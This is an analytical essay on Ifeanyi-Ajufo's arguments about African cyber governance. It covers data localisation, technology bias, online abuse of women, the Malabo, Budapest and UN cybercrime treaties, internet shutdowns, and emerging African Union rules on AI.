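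A later case may have added to the confusion over dates. In December 2020, Reuters cited an internal African Union memo in reporting that suspected Chinese hackers had been copying footage from the headquarters' security cameras. China denied this too. Neither report proves that the Chinese government gave the orders, but an internal memo is better evidence than anonymous sources' recollections, and together the reports make the concern hard to dismiss.

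If *Le Monde* was right, the example weakens the case for localisation more than Ifeanyi-Ajufo says. The data was already in Africa, in an African Union building, and still left because others had supplied and configured the equipment. Foreign ownership also limits the protection that local storage gives. A US law of 2018 lets American authorities order a company within their jurisdiction to hand over data wherever it is stored, so they could demand data from an American company's data centre in Lagos. Encrypting data with keys held only by its African owner would protect against both dangers better than storing it locally, but it requires skills that Ifeanyi-Ajufo says are scarce.

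### Technology designed elsewhere

In *Technology Dependence & Racial Inequality* (2023), the paper from the Harvard fellowship, Ifeanyi-Ajufo connects dependence to discrimination. The way companies design and deploy digital technology disadvantages people of certain races. Debates about this have seldom considered that some societies depend on products from places that give little thought to including all races. Ifeanyi-Ajufo tentatively suggests that this dependence makes racial inequality worse, and proposes human rights by design as the remedy. This means that technology companies should build in safeguards based on standards such as non-discrimination and equality while designing a product.

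The best-known evidence on race comes from facial analysis. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 paper *Gender Shades* tested three commercial systems that classify faces as male or female, using photographs of members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. Error rates were as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women, but never above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. A follow-up the next year found that all three companies had greatly reduced their errors. This supports the idea that companies can do better when they test for bias, and suggests that they could have done so before release. It also shows that products made outside Africa can become more accurate on African faces.

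*IrokoBench* (Adelani et al., 2024) tested 16 language models on questions about mathematics, general knowledge and logical inference that people had translated into 17 African languages. The models did far worse than in English or French. Translating the questions into English first narrowed the gap for some models, which suggests that part of the problem was understanding the language, not the subject. Yoruba scores have since risen quickly in OpenAI's own tests on a general-knowledge exam. GPT-4o, released in 2024, scored about 62% in Yoruba and 89% in English, and GPT-5 scored about 80% in Yoruba a year later.

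This is decent evidence that technology designed elsewhere can serve Africans worse, but it is weaker evidence about race. A Yoruba speaker who asks the question in English gets the better answers, and a speaker of a small European language may have similar trouble. Dependence on imported technology isn't the only cause either. A Nigerian company that trained a model on Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba could easily neglect the country's hundreds of smaller languages, because they offer fewer customers.

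Someone would also have to enforce a duty at the design stage. Human rights treaties bind states, and the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), which say that companies should respect rights, are not legally binding. A government could make the duty enforceable by refusing to buy a system until the seller had published the system's error rates for different groups, though a small country would have much less leverage than the European Union. In Leeds Beckett University's *Influencing cyber governance and championing young Black women in legal tech* (2025), Ifeanyi-Ajufo also calls for more Black women in technology to help address "tech-enhanced racial inequalities". That may well help, but a team of any background will miss problems that it doesn't test for.

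### Online harm to women

*Women and Cyber Rights in Africa* (2024), which Ifeanyi-Ajufo edited with Sebo Tladi, collects work by African women scholars on how new technologies worsen inequality between the sexes. Its subjects include limited digital literacy, crimes that mostly target women, and policies that ignore women. In the 2025 interview, Ifeanyi-Ajufo gives stalking, cyberbullying, body shaming and revenge porn as examples of online abuse that disproportionately affects women.

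This is the same complaint as the one about cyber-militarisation, but from the victim's point of view. Officials may pay more attention to an insult to the president than to a man who posts intimate pictures of a former girlfriend. Section 24, the Nigerian provision that the ECOWAS Court condemned, is officially headed "Cyberstalking". Reform therefore needs care, because women need laws against online abuse that officials can't also use against critics, some of whom are women.

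### What Ifeanyi-Ajufo has said about AI

Ifeanyi-Ajufo's clearest statement about AI is a couple of sentences in a briefing at the UN Security Council's *9662nd meeting* (2024). Ifeanyi-Ajufo said that disinformation and misinformation increasingly undermine peace and security in parts of Africa, and that the use of AI is making this worse. Ifeanyi-Ajufo ended by saying that people become more vulnerable as "disruptive technologies, such as artificial intelligence" affect them more. The briefing gave no example of AI disinformation in an African conflict and did not address how much AI adds to ordinary rumour.

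The warning was reasonable and fairly widely shared. The chair of the African Union Commission said in a statement (African Union, 2025) that unchecked AI would amplify existing threats through disinformation and cyberattacks. Benabid (2026), in *Disinformation in the Age of "AI" in Africa*, similarly describes AI-made falsehoods as multiplying existing tensions. The United Nations University also mentions hate speech towards women and minorities, but says only that observers have "begun" to link generative AI to such harms. None of these sources measures how many people changed their minds or took up arms because of AI.

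People can also be too quick to blame AI. Development Diaries' *Artificial Intelligence and Regulation in Africa* reports that fraudsters used AI to impersonate Moussa Faki, then chair of the African Union Commission. The Union's statement, as quoted there, describes phishing emails sent to foreign capitals from fake addresses to request phone calls. AI may have played a part in the calls, but phishing from fake addresses is a much older method.

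Ifeanyi-Ajufo's 2024 chapter with Rosli examines how AI expands cyber espionage, how national and international approaches to it are developing, and what this means for regulation. The headquarters affair would be a natural case study, although nothing in *Le Monde*'s account required AI. A simple program can make a server copy files every night. AI would be more useful afterwards, for searching years of stolen documents for the few worth reading.

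Ifeanyi-Ajufo's involvement with AI has grown since then. Ifeanyi-Ajufo became technical adviser to the African Union's advisory group on AI in November 2025, and has led the drafting of a Union framework on peace and security in cyberspace that, according to Leeds Beckett University, covers disinformation. In March 2026 Ifeanyi-Ajufo co-hosted an episode of Chatham House's *Africa Aware* (2026) on the continent's digital future, with Thigo as a guest. These activities don't commit Ifeanyi-Ajufo to Thigo's views or to any particular rule for AI.

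What follows is inference. Ifeanyi-Ajufo's criticism of copied data laws extends easily to copied AI laws, and a duty to design against discrimination would cover a language model. The argument about data centres is harder to extend, because a country could store all its citizens' data at home and still depend on a foreign company for the model that processes it.

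## The case for shared African rules based on human rights

Ifeanyi-Ajufo proposes that African states accept common rules to remedy both the repression and the weak protection. The 2023 version of this proposal has five parts. States should ratify the Malabo Convention and join the Budapest Convention as a complement to it. Their national laws should respect the African Charter. Governments should make policy with companies and civil society, in line with Article 26 of the Malabo Convention. They should also build their skills and institutions with foreign help, without becoming dependent on those who provide it.

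Common rules are clearly useful against crime. A fraudster in one country can rob people in ten others, and the police will struggle if those countries define fraud differently or reject one another's evidence. Chatham House puts Africa's losses from cybercrime at more than $4 billion a year. It is much less clear that a treaty will protect people from the governments that sign it.

### What the Malabo Convention protects

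Under Article 25, a party's cybersecurity measures must not infringe the rights in its constitution and in international treaties, particularly the African Charter. The article also lists freedom of expression, a fair hearing and privacy. Listing privacy is useful because the Charter doesn't mention it. But the article gives no test for when a measure infringes a right, and the convention doesn't mention internet shutdowns. The clearest African rule against shutdowns is in the African Commission's 2019 declaration on freedom of expression, under which states must not disrupt people's internet access. The declaration is guidance on the Charter, not a treaty.

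The data chapter is more detailed. Anyone who processes personal data needs consent or another legal basis, must keep to a stated purpose, and must keep the data accurate and secure. People can see their data, correct it and object to its use. An independent authority supervises these rules and can impose fines. However, officials don't need consent when performing a task in the public interest or exercising official authority. A government can also authorise processing for state security by law or regulation after hearing the authority's advice. Like many of the national laws, the chapter is therefore stricter with companies than with the police.

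Ifeanyi-Ajufo concedes that the treaty has several weaknesses. Most of its definitions are less complete than those in the Budapest Convention. Its cybersecurity chapter often puts national sovereignty and discretion ahead of international law, for example by letting each party adopt the criminal laws that it "deems effective". Ifeanyi-Ajufo calls merging data protection with cybersecurity a "setback", since most countries legislate on them separately, but also counts the treaty's breadth as a strength. In an early critique, *The AU's cybercrime response*, Tamarkin thought it unrealistic to expect states to implement the whole text promptly, and advised them to start with cybersecurity and cybercrime. That might well have sped up implementation, but governments would have gained new police powers before citizens gained data rights.

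The speech offences are a more serious problem, and free-speech campaigners have objected to them since the drafting stage. Article 29 requires parties to criminalise spreading racist or xenophobic ideas by computer, and insulting people because of their race, ethnicity, religion or political opinion. Including political opinion is dangerous because a prosecutor could use it against someone who mocks supporters of the ruling party. The Budapest Convention leaves racist speech to a separate, optional protocol that does not cover political opinion. Article 25 should in principle limit Malabo's offences, but a judge would have to be willing to apply it. In 2022, Paradigm Initiative similarly argued that a purely criminal approach to cybercrime will inevitably restrict or suppress rights.

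Parties could fix some of this by amending the convention. In the interview with Oxford's Global Economic Governance Programme, Ifeanyi-Ajufo suggested changing parts of it to suit the region better, and by December 2024 the African Union Commission was presenting plans for a revision, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #8 AFRICAN UNION OPEN FORUM 2024* (2024). Banning blanket shutdowns and dropping the political insult offence would do more for rights than having several more countries ratify the present text.

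### Shutdowns in states that ratified

Governments that ratified the convention have still restricted the internet. Ifeanyi-Ajufo's 2023 list of recent offenders included Senegal, which had ratified years earlier. *The African Union Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection*, by CIPIT, a technology law centre in Nairobi, also lists Guinea, Mozambique and Mauritius among the ratifying states. Senegal, Guinea, Mauritania, Mozambique and Togo have all cut or restricted access since the treaty took effect in June 2023. Mauritius ordered a block on social media shortly before its November 2024 election but reversed the order within about a day.

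So far there is no good evidence that ratifying the treaty reduces shutdowns. None of the four countries with the most shutdowns from 2016 to 2024 (Ethiopia, Sudan, Algeria and Chad) had ratified it by the end of that period, but there are other possible explanations, since two of the four had civil wars and Algeria cuts access during exams. Ghana, which has ratified, kept its networks on during elections both before and after doing so. A proper test would compare the same countries before and after they ratified, and three years is a short time for that.

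A sceptic would say this was predictable, because a treaty can do little against a government that restricts rights on purpose. That is mostly true of the Malabo Convention. The states that most need it can stay out. It has no court of its own, and parties settle disputes by negotiation or similar means. This is little use to a citizen whose phone has stopped working, and other governments rarely have much reason to complain on that citizen's behalf.

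But treaties can also help people inside a country. Beth Simmons's book *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) found that human rights treaties did the most good in countries that were neither stable democracies nor outright dictatorships, where people had a reason to use them and some chance of succeeding. The ECOWAS Court's rulings against Nigeria fit this finding, but they relied on the African Charter and a UN covenant rather than the Malabo Convention, which Nigeria has not ratified. Every African Union member except Morocco is a party to the Charter, so Ifeanyi-Ajufo's call for laws consistent with it needs no new ratifications. This seems to be the strongest part of the proposed remedy.

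### Votes for Russia's treaty

The Budapest Convention is more useful for investigations because its parties include the United States and most of Europe, where many of the big technology companies keep their data. Ifeanyi-Ajufo regretted that only about five African states had ratified it, while 32 had voted for the Russian-backed UN resolution of December 2018, which asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on cybercrime. A year later, about 30 African states voted to start negotiating a new treaty. Ifeanyi-Ajufo sees this as evidence that African states lean towards Russia and China, which supply technology and promote strong state control of the internet.

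The comparison is not very fair, because voting to collect opinions is easy, whereas joining the Budapest Convention requires an invitation and usually new laws. The number of African parties was also slightly out of date by May 2023, because Nigeria had become the sixth in 2022. It has since grown to 13, and the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists Benin, Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, Rwanda, São Tomé and Príncipe, Sierra Leone and Tunisia among recent accessions. Many African governments evidently saw no need to choose between the two.

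Another, simpler explanation for the votes is that a state may reasonably prefer a treaty it helps to write, whoever proposed the talks. According to the legal scholar Mailyn Fidler, South Africa was the only African state that took part in negotiating the Budapest Convention, and it had to ask to be included. It later refused to ratify the convention because of concerns about sovereignty. Ifeanyi-Ajufo makes much the same point in the 2024 workshop slides, noting that the UN talks let Africa take part on equal terms. Twenty-five African states attended the first session and 35 attended the sixth. Algeria chaired the talks, and Egypt and Nigeria were among the vice-chairs.

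More seriously, Ifeanyi-Ajufo told the Oxford interviewer that most African countries were inclined towards the Russian and Chinese view of the draft article on human rights, and that Russia had even spoken for some of them, including Burkina Faso. At the final session in August 2024, Iran forced a vote on deleting the paragraph that says the convention does not permit the suppression of human rights, and lost by 102 votes to 23, with 26 abstentions. Sudan and Libya voted with Iran and Russia. Even if every vote for deletion had been African, that would be fewer than half of Africa's 54 UN members. This suggests that "most" was too strong by the end of the negotiations, though the vote doesn't show what delegates said in earlier rounds, and some who disliked the paragraph may have abstained or stayed away.

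Russia did not get the treaty it wanted either. According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*, it had asked for offences such as extremism, subversion and discrediting the authorities, but got a text about hacking and fraud that it plans to ratify only with reservations. The core of the text copies the Budapest Convention, according to CIVICUS's *The global reach of the UN Convention against Cybercrime*. Some African requests also failed, including Nigeria's proposal to add cyberstalking. Nigeria's own law punished annoying messages as cyberstalking.

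### The UN convention's safeguards and prospects

The UN Convention against Cybercrime has three main safeguards:

- Parties must carry out the treaty consistently with their obligations under human rights law, and nothing in it permits them to suppress freedoms such as expression, belief and peaceful assembly.
- Investigators' powers must respect proportionality and be subject to conditions such as independent review and a right to a remedy, though domestic law decides how these apply.
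- A state can refuse to help another if it has substantial grounds to believe that the request aims to punish someone for their political opinions, religion, ethnicity or similar reasons.

The right to refuse protects a dissident abroad better than one at home, and only if the country receiving the request is willing to refuse it. The treaty also has a very wide scope, since states can ask one another for electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Nigeria's original offence of sending offensive messages carried three years, so it would have fallen just short, but a parliament can easily lengthen a sentence.

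Propp (2026), in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, counted 96 signatures in early December but only three of the 40 ratifications the convention needs to take effect. The three are from Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, according to Verdragenbank's *Verdrag van de Verenigde Naties tegen cybercriminaliteit*, a Dutch government list. Qatar rejected the articles on child abuse material, grooming and sharing intimate images without consent. The last of these matters to Ifeanyi-Ajufo, who has named revenge porn as an abuse that mostly affects women. The list also shows that 22 African countries had signed by September 2026, including Algeria, Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa.

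| Treaty | African states bound | Date |
|---|---|---|
| African Charter | 54 | 2026 |
| Malabo Convention | 16, or 20 by an unconfirmed count | October 2025; 2026 |
| Budapest Convention | 13 | October 2025 |
| UN Convention against Cybercrime | None; at least 22 have signed | December 2026; September 2026 |

States still disagree about who may monitor how they apply the UN treaty. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, report that talks in January 2026 failed to settle how campaign groups could take part in the parties' meetings. One proposal would restrict references to the situation in particular countries. A Nigerian group that wanted to discuss Nigerian arrests might then have to describe them without mentioning Nigeria, which would fall short of what Ifeanyi-Ajufo means by involving civil society. At another UN meeting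 in January 2027, states will consider negotiating a supplementary protocol, which Propp sees as an opening for Russia to try again.

Ifeanyi-Ajufo does not seem to have published a signed assessment of the treaty's final text. The April 2024 slides praised the treaty's promises of training and cooperation, but questioned whether African states could implement it and whether a narrow list of crimes would satisfy governments worried about hate speech and defamation. Chatham House, where Ifeanyi-Ajufo is an associate fellow, made similar points when the treaty opened for signature. It welcomed Africa's leading role but warned of another "paper" treaty. It mainly proposed that the African Union write model laws, track each state's progress and publish guidance on applying cybercrime laws consistently with human rights.

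### The African Union's limits and foreign help

The Union may not be strong enough for that job. It had only observer status in the cybercrime talks, and the African Group, a negotiating bloc, did not represent its position. In a common position on international law in cyberspace, the African Union (2024) encouraged its members to ratify the Malabo Convention, with little visible effect.

Ifeanyi-Ajufo therefore wants regional communities to do more, although they have no enforceable duty to follow the cybersecurity plans of the Union's Commission. ECOWAS has the best tools, because its court can hear a citizen's complaint, but its cybercrime directive did not prevent shutdowns in member states. Governments can also leave ECOWAS, as Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger did in January 2025. Niger remains a party to the Malabo Convention, but that treaty has no court.

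Ifeanyi-Ajufo also proposes that "champion" countries guide their neighbours, and gives Morocco, Egypt, Ghana and Mauritius as examples. Ghana is a sensible choice. But Egypt and Morocco had not ratified the Malabo Convention, and Egypt has a long record of jailing people for what they post. Egypt and Morocco may be good teachers of network defence, but they are poor models for respecting rights online.

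Many African states also depend on other countries for training, and Ifeanyi-Ajufo complains of "donor superiority", meaning that whoever pays chooses the priorities. Ifeanyi-Ajufo's own work shows how hard this dependence is to avoid. According to Leeds Beckett University, Britain's foreign ministry supports the African Union's draft framework on peace and security in cyberspace, with Ifeanyi-Ajufo as principal investigator. A British-funded project led from a British university is an awkward model for ending dependence, although Union members took part in the consultations and British money doesn't prove British control.

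Skills are scarce. Ifeanyi-Ajufo cites 2022 research that found 17 of 54 African countries had a national cybersecurity strategy and only three of those strategies met minimum standards. But a government that gets better at catching criminals may also get better at spying on its critics. The software that recovers a fraudster's deleted messages works equally well on a journalist's phone, and the Malabo, Budapest and UN conventions all provide for investigators to intercept communications. Ifeanyi-Ajufo has said that skills transfers need "defined accountability mechanisms", without specifying them. Donors could start with help that is hard to misuse, such as training judges and data protection officers or securing hospitals, and provide interception tools only where a court must approve each use and someone outside the police checks the records.

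### The Security Council briefing

Ifeanyi-Ajufo took these arguments to the UN Security Council on 20 June 2024, at its second formal meeting on threats in cyberspace. Much of the briefing concerned attacks on African states. Hackers had disrupted the African Union Commission's email, blocked access to more than 5,000 Kenyan government services and forced Malawi to stop issuing passports. Ifeanyi-Ajufo also quoted the Kenyan regulator's figure of 860 million cyberattacks in 2023. Counts this large usually include harmless automated probes, so the passport case is more informative.

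Ifeanyi-Ajufo then told the Council that states breach human rights "under the pretext of cybersecurity" by shutting down the internet, especially during armed conflicts. These shutdowns violate people's rights to communicate and get information, and have also "prevented effective humanitarian action". Aid workers need phones to learn which roads are safe, and families need them to receive money. The briefing named no country, but during a blackout in Sudan in February 2024, volunteers lost the banking app they used to pay for community kitchens. Governments are not the only danger, as many people blamed that blackout on the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group fighting the army.

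Ifeanyi-Ajufo's requests to the Council were mostly about security. Ifeanyi-Ajufo asked it to support regional training, incident response teams and 24-hour contact points, to consider a working group on peace and security in cyberspace, and to add cybersecurity to the UN's cooperation with regional organisations. Ifeanyi-Ajufo also wanted all regions to implement the UN norms of responsible state behaviour and called for principles that would hold governments accountable.

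None of these requests dealt directly with shutdowns. Ifeanyi-Ajufo could have asked the Council to demand working communications whenever it demands access for aid convoys, or to have UN missions report blackouts. Any such proposal would have faced Russian and Chinese vetoes, and two of the Council's African members at the time, Algeria and Mozambique, might have disliked it too. Four months later, Mozambique cut mobile internet after its disputed election. Even so, the requests were much milder than the complaint.

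### African rules for AI

The African Union is now making rules for AI through some of the same bodies. In June 2024, its Peace and Security Council, which has 15 member states and deals with conflicts, asked for an advisory group on AI in government and military use that would report every six months. The group first met on 6 March 2025, with experts from the continent's five regions, according to Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence and its impact on peace, security and governance* (2025). Ifeanyi-Ajufo became the group's technical adviser that November, so she had no official part in setting it up.

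The African Commission started from rights instead of security. Its *Study on human and peoples' rights and artificial intelligence* (2025) goes through the Charter's individual rights, including fair trial, expression, work and health, and the rights of whole peoples, such as development and self-determination. It warns that AI can enable mass surveillance and worsen biased policing, and that foreign companies take Africans' data without proper consent. These warnings are close to Ifeanyi-Ajufo's concerns about data colonialism and imported technology. The study isn't binding, but the Commission also hears complaints under the Charter, so its reading of those rights could eventually affect the outcome of a case.

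On 16 April 2026 the Peace and Security Council held a ministerial meeting on AI. The Council called for transparency, accountability, respect for international law and AI systems in African languages, and said that Africa should control its own AI technology to guarantee its sovereignty. Dersso and Habu (2026), in *From Optimism to AI Realism*, welcomed the Council's greater attention to risks but thought it needed a more comprehensive human rights framework, covering biometric surveillance, misuse of facial recognition, data privacy and the spread of "digital authoritarian tools". Dersso chaired the African Commission when it called for its study in 2021, so he is not a neutral observer. The criticism is still a good one, because sovereignty over AI can mean that nobody outside may question how a government uses its cameras, as well as that the government is free from a foreign supplier.

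Chatham House warned in 2024 that cybersecurity policy could become an extension of military influence once the Peace and Security Council took the lead. The same could happen with AI, since the advisory group reports to a body that deals with armed conflict. Dersso and Habu suggest using the Malabo Convention to strengthen AI governance. Its most useful provision for this is probably the ban on fully automated decisions, which resembles the one in Nigeria's data protection law. But the ban would do little to protect a protester identified by a camera in a crowd, because a police officer would normally make the arrest.
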